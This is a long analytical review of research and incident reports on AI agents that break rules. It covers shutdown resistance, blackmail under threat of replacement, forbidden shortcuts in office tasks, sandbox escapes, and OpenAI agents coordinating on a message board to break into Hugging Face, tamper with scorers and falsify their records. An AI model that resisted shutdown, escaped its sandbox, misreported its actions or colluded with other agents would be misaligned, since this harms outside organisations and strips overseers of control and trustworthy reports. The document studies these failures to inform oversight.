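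The main obstacle is that a single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers could spend less by running an agent to step 1,000 once, saving its record and starting several continuations from there. But 400 continuations from four saved runs would be much weaker evidence than 400 separate runs, because continuations of the same run share a history.

The experiment would still test only the length of a run, not the lack of supervision. Separating the two would require a person to review the work every 100 steps in a randomly chosen half of the runs. Supervision might prevent intrusions by reminding the agent of a forgotten rule, or only because the reviewer stops a bad run before the agent reaches the server. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed agents that reach the login while nobody is watching would show whether the reviews had changed their behaviour.

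## Why agents break rules they still remember

Some agents break a rule shortly after reading it, so forgetting cannot explain every violation. Suppose an agent is moving a hotel's database, and every summary of its work includes the owner's instruction to use only the access it already has. On Sunday the hotel's server rejects the agent's login, and the agent breaks in even though it can still read the instruction.

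The agent might do this because it thinks its instructions conflict. The owner also asked for every reservation by Monday morning, and the agent wrongly guesses that this request matters more than the rule. Or it might understand that the rule takes priority but still put finishing the task first. It might suspect that it is being tested, that the hotel is fictional, and that getting in is the puzzle it is meant to solve. It might also value its own continuation and expect the owner to replace it if it fails.

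Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the wording or the stakes. Each change should affect the number of violations differently:

| Why the agent breaks the rule | Instructions say the rule comes first | Task becomes more important | Obeying means the agent's deletion | Obeying no longer hinders the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reads its instructions as conflicting | Violations stop | Little change | Little change | Violations stop |
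| It ranks the task above the rule | Some continue | More | Little change | Violations stop |
| It suspects a test | Fewer, if the wording rules out a puzzle | More or fewer, since drama can look staged | More or fewer, for the same reason | Fewer, since less is left to solve |
| It values its own continuation | Some continue | Little change | More | Some continue |

Clearer wording is an imperfect way to separate the first two explanations, because a forceful enough instruction may also overcome a strong preference for finishing. The last column is more useful for detecting self-preservation, because an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done.

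### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models fetched each problem by running a small program. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

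In that version, the models had a task and a warning that something was about to interrupt it, but nobody had told them to accept shutdown, so those figures don't measure disobedience. When Palisade added a user's instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when told that the instruction took "priority over literally any other instruction".

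Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for the same strict wording, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97%. The difference is probably due to where the instruction was placed. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, but Palisade also tested them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and found more resistance there. If placement does explain the gap, the same sentence almost eliminated Grok 4's resistance in the user's message but didn't reduce it in the system prompt, so unclear wording can't be the whole reason for the difference.

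Thorstad doubts that the experiments show widespread resistance. He points out that they used a single task, that most of the resistance after clearer instructions came from one model, and that nobody would have suffered significant harm. The last point matters little for everyday disobedience, because an agent that ignores a clear instruction in a harmless test has still disobeyed.

### What clearer instructions changed

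Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test in July 2025 and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would prevent it from completing the task. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, counts a run as compliant only if the model immediately makes the request that triggers shutdown. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, since a model that looked around first and then complied would still fail.

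- With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs.
- When the user warned it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, it complied in 84%.
- When the user also said that this took precedence over everything else, and explained how to comply, it complied in 100%.
- It still complied in 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.
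- With the original instructions, but with the shutdown coming after it had submitted its answers, it again complied in 100%.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs in each of the last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

The last two results are evidence against a strong desire for self-preservation, since neither the threat of deletion nor the end of the task produced the pattern expected from such a desire. But the model may not have reacted to the threat because it doubted the threat was real, which the researchers think is quite plausible.

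The third version also told Gemini to keep requesting tasks, because it had sometimes responded to the shutdown message by doing nothing, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the earlier "non-compliance" was therefore confusion about how to comply. The researchers also found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective in their own test, so the perfect score depended on the particular wording.

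Gemini's reasoning often mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. This possibility came up in 33% of non-compliant runs without the warning and 89% of those with it. Combined with the compliance rates, these shares imply that the warning cut non-compliant runs that didn't mention this possibility from about 62% of all runs to 2%, but cut those that did only from about 31% to 14%. The warning seems to have resolved most of the conflict between instructions but left many runs in which the reasoning treated the message as a possible trick.

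One commenter thought the original warning was clear enough, since you wouldn't hide your pen if someone set you a maths quiz and told you to let people take it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If you found the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, you might well assume that getting round the early ending was the real puzzle.

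### Ladish's explanation and the dispute over motives

Palisade agreed that clearer instructions reduce resistance, but said that this "often does not eliminate it" and that real agents will often face conflicting instructions, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Palisade also concluded that self-preservation and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". In a statement quoted by Live Science, it said the most likely explanation was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put completing tasks above carefully following instructions.

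Ladish, Palisade's director, gives a fuller version of this explanation in an interview that Obsolete reprints. He says that models learn to get around obstacles as they work through hundreds of thousands of coding and maths problems in training, and that they then treat a shutdown script as another obstacle, much like a missing file. Ladish found OpenAI's Codex Mini especially "relentless". By his paraphrase, its typical excuse was that it had technically violated the higher-level instruction because this was necessary to complete the task.

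This explanation fits the finding that models stop resisting once they have finished the task, and it fits what reward calculations predict when training rewards only finished work. But it is hard to distinguish from the explanation that the instructions were ambiguous, because a model that had learned to favour the task would probably also interpret an unclear instruction in the task's favour. The experiments show that the wording of the instructions had a large effect on resistance, but they can't show that training caused it, because none of them varied the models' training.

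Commenters on DeepMind's post debated whether this should count as an instrumental goal. One argued that the models had recognised that staying on would help them finish, but didn't consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. On this view, clearer wording suppresses the reasoning but doesn't remove it, and training on long tasks will strengthen it. A DeepMind researcher distinguished between avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and avoiding it in every context. He thought the experiments gave no evidence that the models avoid shutdown in every context, and that developers could fairly easily control the task-related kind if they could put limits in the instructions and rely on the model to obey them.

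The commenter asked whether a general reminder to obey the user's intent would have been enough. The researcher conceded that it wouldn't, because the model sometimes concluded that the test required disabling the script. This is a serious problem for someone who leaves an agent alone for a weekend. The owner of the booking website can forbid the agent from entering the hotel's server only if they foresee that it might try. For anything they don't foresee, they have to rely on a general rule about permission, and these tests give little reason to think that such a rule works as well as a specific one.

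### Seven office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026), a preprint, describes a more realistic test of ten models on seven tasks that a remote assistant might do. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can reduce its services or request an extension. It can also take credits from another team, which requires the finance department's approval. Other tasks tempt the agent to override maintenance controls, submit a job under someone else's account, interfere with a scheduled shutdown or leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

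A program checks the files and services afterwards to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Each task has eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 168 runs per model. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including two cases that the researchers added after reviewing the records.

The violation rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. No other model exceeded 6.5%. The two models with no violations faced the same rules and obstacles as the rest, so neither the wording of the rules nor the task makes a violation inevitable.

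The versions differ in ways that bear on the four explanations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the first and last versions below, and the rest follow from the differences and total they report:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut, permitted route works | 4 |
| Same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Stakes are critical | 4 |
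| Stakes are critical, with an existential framing | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, permitted route is blocked | 37 |

Agents broke a clear prohibition in only 54 of the 86 cases counted in the headline rate. In another 18 the policy permitted the shortcut, and in the remaining 14 it was vague. Of the 54 clear violations, 37 came from the version with no permitted way to finish. When a permitted route worked, agents broke a clear prohibition in 2% of runs.

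Blocking that route had by far the largest effect. Blocking it creates the conflict between task and rule that the first two explanations both require, so the result supports them together without showing which is right. The contrast between useful and useless shortcuts also suggests that agents took shortcuts to finish the task, not because they liked forbidden actions. Self-preservation explains little. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and two of them, the cloud credits and the maintenance controls, had nothing to do with the agent's survival.

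Raising the stakes had no effect, but that doesn't show whether agents rank the task above the rule. The permitted route was open in both high-stakes versions, so an agent that cared intensely about the task could still finish it without breaking the rule. A fair test would both raise the stakes and block that route, which none of the eight versions did.

In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version of the three most troublesome tasks with the two Gemini models. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a specific statement of the rule, and an approved way to report being stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. The reminder took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7 of 9 runs to none, but the most effective change for Gemini 3 Flash only lowered its count from 6 of 9 to 3. With so few runs this is only a hint, but Pro behaved more like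 a model that had misjudged its priorities, while Flash behaved more like one that put the task first.

An agent can find ambiguity in a rule because it needs a way to finish its task. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent took another team's credits, then returned them because the rules banned such transfers. Later it decided that the other team's account was an internal resource and took the credits again. The agent had understood the ban, and it reinterpreted the rule only after obeying it had left the task unfinished.

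Two other models faced the same 500-credit shortage after making every permitted saving. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later.

### Tests of self-preservation on newer systems

Shutdown resistance has also appeared outside maths tests. In Palisade Research's *Technical Report* of February 2026, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room that contained a large red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Palisade Research says an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 of 100 simulated trials. The pattern is much the same as in the maths test. Because a patrol has no natural end, the model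 was always in the middle of its task, so the experiment can't show whether it resisted shutdown to continue its task or simply to stay on.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests are better evidence for self-preservation. In one, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In related tests, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without a conflict over goals, and explicit warnings did not stop this completely. But the emails supplied both the threat and the material for blackmail, which makes it harder to rule out that the models were role-playing in an obviously contrived story. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests.

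Some agents break rules for reasons outside the four explanations. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. Protecting another model neither finishes the agent's own task nor keeps the agent running. The researchers suggest the models may be copying human protectiveness, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

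An agent may also disagree with its instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a test that put agents in a fictional AI company planning an experiment to remove a model's internal representations of its own introspection. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Most of the other models also intervened without permission in some runs (Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20), but they almost always told the team.

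Clearer priorities would probably not have helped much, since the lead had already said the decision was final. We can't infer much about ordinary work from the rates, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one while testing some of the models. But the results show that an agent can break a rule because it objects to the order itself, and the usual remedies for ambiguity and excessive persistence don't address that.

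### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of this evidence depends on what agents write before they act. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues treat it as "defeasible evidence", which other evidence can overturn. They found that it usually fitted the view that agents take shortcuts to finish the task, and a review of the records supported this explanation in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the permitted route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limit. In the 14 where it had not opened such a document, it may never have seen the rule.

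An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what it knew and planned than of why it acted. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should therefore "intervene subtly", then interfered with the experiment that way. When an agent works out a complicated plan in writing, the written steps must be roughly right for the plan to succeed, but the stated motive can be wrong without affecting the plan.

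Agents' later accounts are even weaker evidence. Gemini first told the team that the run had finished without errors. It admitted to hiding its actions and putting its own judgement above the project lead's orders only when she asked detailed questions. The confession matches the record of its actions, but Gemini explained its reasons in answer to a question that invited an explanation. In the cloud-credit task, Gemini 3 Flash described a transfer as "finance-approved" when nobody had approved it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches don't by themselves establish deliberate deception.

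The absence of a stated motive is also hard to interpret. The same team found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, but they couldn't search some of the reasoning because it was encrypted. Training can also stop a model from writing down a motive without stopping it from acting on that motive, as Google found when a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Lynch and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference.

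When an agent mentions a test, its behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. Gemini 2.5 Pro suspected that its situation was a puzzle and tried to get around the shutdown. In the office tasks, agents took no shortcut in ten of the 11 runs where they clearly suspected a test. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that violating the policy would mean failing "an alignment test".

An agent's reasoning sometimes contains evidence against the motive it seems to suggest. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a Claude Mythos agent attacked a real software project that it had mistaken for part of the exercise. According to Obsolete, the agent went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation, then concluded that the consequences were "genuine" and continued. If the agent had been willing to attack only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should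 have stopped at that point.

The most reliable way to find out why a model broke a rule is to test its stated reason by changing the situation. Gemini's reasoning suggested that it didn't know whether the maths or the shutdown took priority, and when DeepMind told it which did, it stopped resisting shutdown. Some models remarked that the maths problems were very easy, and seemed to see the shutdown script as the only real challenge. Palisade tried harder problems, but the models resisted about as often as before.

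## Two OpenAI cases from 2026

Palisade and DeepMind designed their experiments to test whether models would resist shutdown. In two OpenAI cases from 2026, agents escaped their sandboxes although nobody had set out to test for that. The first involved a long-running model that OpenAI was testing internally, and the second ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the main model in each case for long or persistent work, so both cases are relevant to the claim about training, although neither was a controlled experiment.

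### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI described the first case, which involved the long-running model whose memory for instructions it improved through training, on 20 July 2026. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

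The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But it followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and used it to publish the result.

The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it bypassed the block that stopped it. The block was a second sign that public posting was not allowed, and the model could have stopped and asked which instruction applied.

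Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met the same barrier. They had apparently meant to post on GitHub too, so the misreading was probably not new. OpenAI says these models were less persistent, but they also failed to find a weakness and might have used one if they had. Researchers could test this by putting the earlier models in a sandbox with an obvious flaw. Time also mattered, since a ten-minute limit would probably have stopped the new model too.

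OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another task, the same model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model changed its approach to get past it. Its comments to the user and its reasoning both described this openly. The model was evidently not hiding its actions from people, but a user who reads the comments hours later is too late to stop them. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to evaluate the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something no one would approve.

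OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these failures, so it paused internal access and built new tests from them. Besides the memory training, it added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked what the agent is doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

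The low severity may partly reflect luck. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The monitor also makes it hard to tell how much the model has changed, because when a run is paused, nobody finds out what the agent would have done next.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

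On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence linking its agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether an AI can attack software. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark in sandboxes without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it left out the safeguards and standing instructions it uses in its products. In later tests, those safeguards and instructions made such behaviour far rarer.

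An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The company traces the events back to training tasks in May:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training can't get a file it needs and leaves a note on a shared service, asking other agents to upload it. |
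| 13 May | Other agents start finding such notes and adding their own, which turns the service into a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices the board and some of the forbidden access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service. An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym run, but they let it continue. |
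| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the service down. OpenAI discovers the intrusion and rebuilds the service, which erases the board. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations. By the end of 8 July, agents are back on the internet and have a new board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shares them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code collections. |
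| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and says so publicly the next day. |

People at OpenAI had therefore noticed parts of this activity three times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the first two warnings, in late May and on 27 June. The third was the outage in July, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

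OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The events of May make it look less exceptional. The first note came from an agent that needed a missing protein database for a task unrelated to hacking. By 26 May, agents had also found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in, but it was training the research model while the first board existed, so the model may have picked up the habit there.

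OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents took part in the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran the research model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part in the board.

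### Impossible tasks and longer runs

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be hard. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be attacked through the named flaw, which is well above the number left unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have earned credit for some of these tasks by getting the flag another way, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

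The 93% figure is strong evidence that agents look for forbidden routes when they have no permitted way to finish. It fits the results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, where blocking the permitted route had by far the largest effect. But agents on unsolved tasks also tend to run longer, because they never finish and rarely give up. The extra time could explain some of the difference, even if an hour on an unsolved task was no riskier than an hour on any other.

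OpenAI also varied its agents' reasoning effort, which limits how much text a model can write as it works through a task. Some agents had far more than OpenAI's products allow. A chart for the main model shows that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to find and use the board. OpenAI concludes that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and reach the board.

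This supports the more-chances claim, but it can't show whether the risk per step rose, because agents with more time would find the board more often even at a constant risk. Reasoning effort can also change more than the length of a run:

- A model that reasons more before each action may think of unusual routes that it would otherwise miss.
- An agent that runs for days is more likely to be working when other agents have filled the board with tools and advice.
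- The extra effort probably goes mostly to agents on tasks they can't solve, because the others finish and stop.

To separate these effects, OpenAI could take agents that had not yet found the board and count how many found it in each successive hour. It would need to compare new and old agents on equally difficult tasks during the same hours of the same day.

METR's reconstruction suggests that, at least for joining the attack, the timing of events mattered more than how long an agent had been running. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. Agents that arrived on the board during this period also joined very quickly. The risk of joining rose sharply for all of them at about the same time, apparently because of news from other agents. On a chart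 that counted hours from the start of each run, this could look like an effect of working longer.

### Why agents went on after finding a cheat

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the full report that the agents found a general cheat within four hours. They had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target program. OpenAI's scorer would have given these flags full marks if the agents had submitted them.

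They held back because the paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. They called agents that had already seen the flag "poisoned", since those agents' records would show the cheating. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate by swapping in easier target programs, tampering with the scorer or falsifying their records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that some attacked Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, and that none of this improved their scores.

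When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. METR's investigation found a different main reason. It used an AI system to identify the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many agents had several:

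| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

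Around 60 of the agents took part in the attack mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, and says the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find records of earlier attempts, and reasoned that even failed ones might contain something new.

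These findings fit Christiano's suggestion that training could make a system want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. An agent that only wanted to capture the flag could have stopped on the first night. But under their instructions, agents would also fail if they used any other flaw, so satisfying the scorer was part of the task as they understood it. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials are better evidence of instrumental goals than ROME's cryptocurrency mining, because these agents wrote about wanting them and then used such access.

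The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face because they put passing the test above the limits of their task, not because they misunderstood those limits. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

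### How agents took on one another's goals

The agent that started the new board had decided its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. About ten hours later, it met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over its notes. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

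If agents can leave notes for their successors, the search for a forbidden route can continue for days, even if a developer limits each agent to a few hours. A per-run limit would then reduce the risk less than the formula for a single run suggests.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Coordinating agents looked for others with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could ruin their tasks. One agreed to bring down its own target program to test whether a substitute would load in its place, reasoning, "We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the information would save hundreds. It then decided to go ahead, although METR did not confirm that it ran the test.

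Messages could also weaken an agent's objections. OpenAI describes an agent that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, and another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could be manipulated into unintended behaviour. In METR's records, another agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue, noting that the task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it".

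This resembles goal drift, except that text from other agents changed the agent's direction. One agent said it had started with an ordinary task and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. *Inherited Goal Drift* found something similar when newer models continued from a weaker agent's record. Training that rewarded collaboration probably contributed too, and agents may not have learned to distrust requests from outside the official tool.

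But orders from other agents can't explain most of the attack. Only 25 of the 100 agents gave an assignment as a reason for joining, and 21 wanted to help others, while nearly all hoped to learn about the scorer. The board probably had its largest effect by giving a working method to agents with the same aim. The agents also didn't obey each other consistently. Some ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan.

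### Agents that refused

At least one agent recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and refused to take part. A second agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen credentials. METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

One agent also had the idea of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and it asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected has the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files on the company's servers. If they were the same agent, it objected to manipulating a person even though it had been willing to break into a company's systems.

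These cases show that the models could recognise a limit and respect it, even while other agents urged them to continue. A message from another agent could make a model either more or less likely to respect a limit. But these are a few examples from a very large set, so they cannot be used to estimate reliably how often the models refuse.

None of the agents told a human. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone but didn't look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead. In the office tasks, agents took fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report being stuck, so a similar channel might have helped here. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

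### Limits of the two investigations

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, limiting it to events between 26 June and 13 July. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR therefore could not test OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier.

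OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some decisions about the report. It stands by its conclusions.

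The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected, which covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The final set of about 1,300 records covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators discovered only after getting this larger set that agents had falsified some entries in their own records. At least 96 records contained such entries. All the falsified entries METR noticed were small and obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones.

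The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

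No outside group has similarly checked OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks and reasoning effort. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and confirming the report's claims was outside the scope of METR's work. OpenAI also has an interest in how people understand the incident. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation, according to Axios.

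The most useful missing evidence is about the agents that never used the board. OpenAI chose most of the records it shared with METR by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so the records show what those agents were thinking but not how they differed from the rest. OpenAI could compare agents that had the same model, task and budget but differed in whether they found the board. If the agents that never found it also tried to break into outside systems, the impossible tasks probably mattered more than messages from other agents.

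## Other incidents and how often agents misbehave

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had got into a real organisation's systems. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta each reported a case too.

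### Agents that believed they were offline

The tests asked an agent to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where the agent could look. The internet was in fact open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments. The models also ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic counts the six runs as three incidents, because four of them affected the same company:

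| Model | Runs | What it did | Did it realise the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Yes, in all four runs, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 outside systems and gave it access to a security company | It considered the possibility early on, then decided it was in a simulation |
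| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Only late in the run, and then it stopped |

A false belief explains part of this. An agent told to attack simulated computers, and assured that it can reach no others, has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. But the belief isn't the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 continued after discovering that its target was real. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but by Anthropic's count it reasoned this way in only two of the four runs.

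Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It needed an account to publish the software, and at one point it looked for money to buy a phone number so that it could open one. Anthropic thinks going this far was wrong regardless of what the model believed. Believing that the internet was simulated was also convenient, since it allowed Mythos 5 to continue its task. The Gemini agent in the office tests similarly reinterpreted a ban that had left it short of cloud credits.

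The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and two of the models contributed only one run each.

Meta's case also involved Irregular. Meta said in a statement printed by The News that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access during a test, and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered another company's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed this, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases.

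Neither Meta's statement nor Irregular's reply covers what Meta told the model or whether the model knew the service was real. If the setup matched Anthropic's, the model may also have believed it was offline, but that is a guess. In September, Ball (2026) complained in *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta had promised a full retrospective and then wrote only fifteen words about the website its model breached.

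### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

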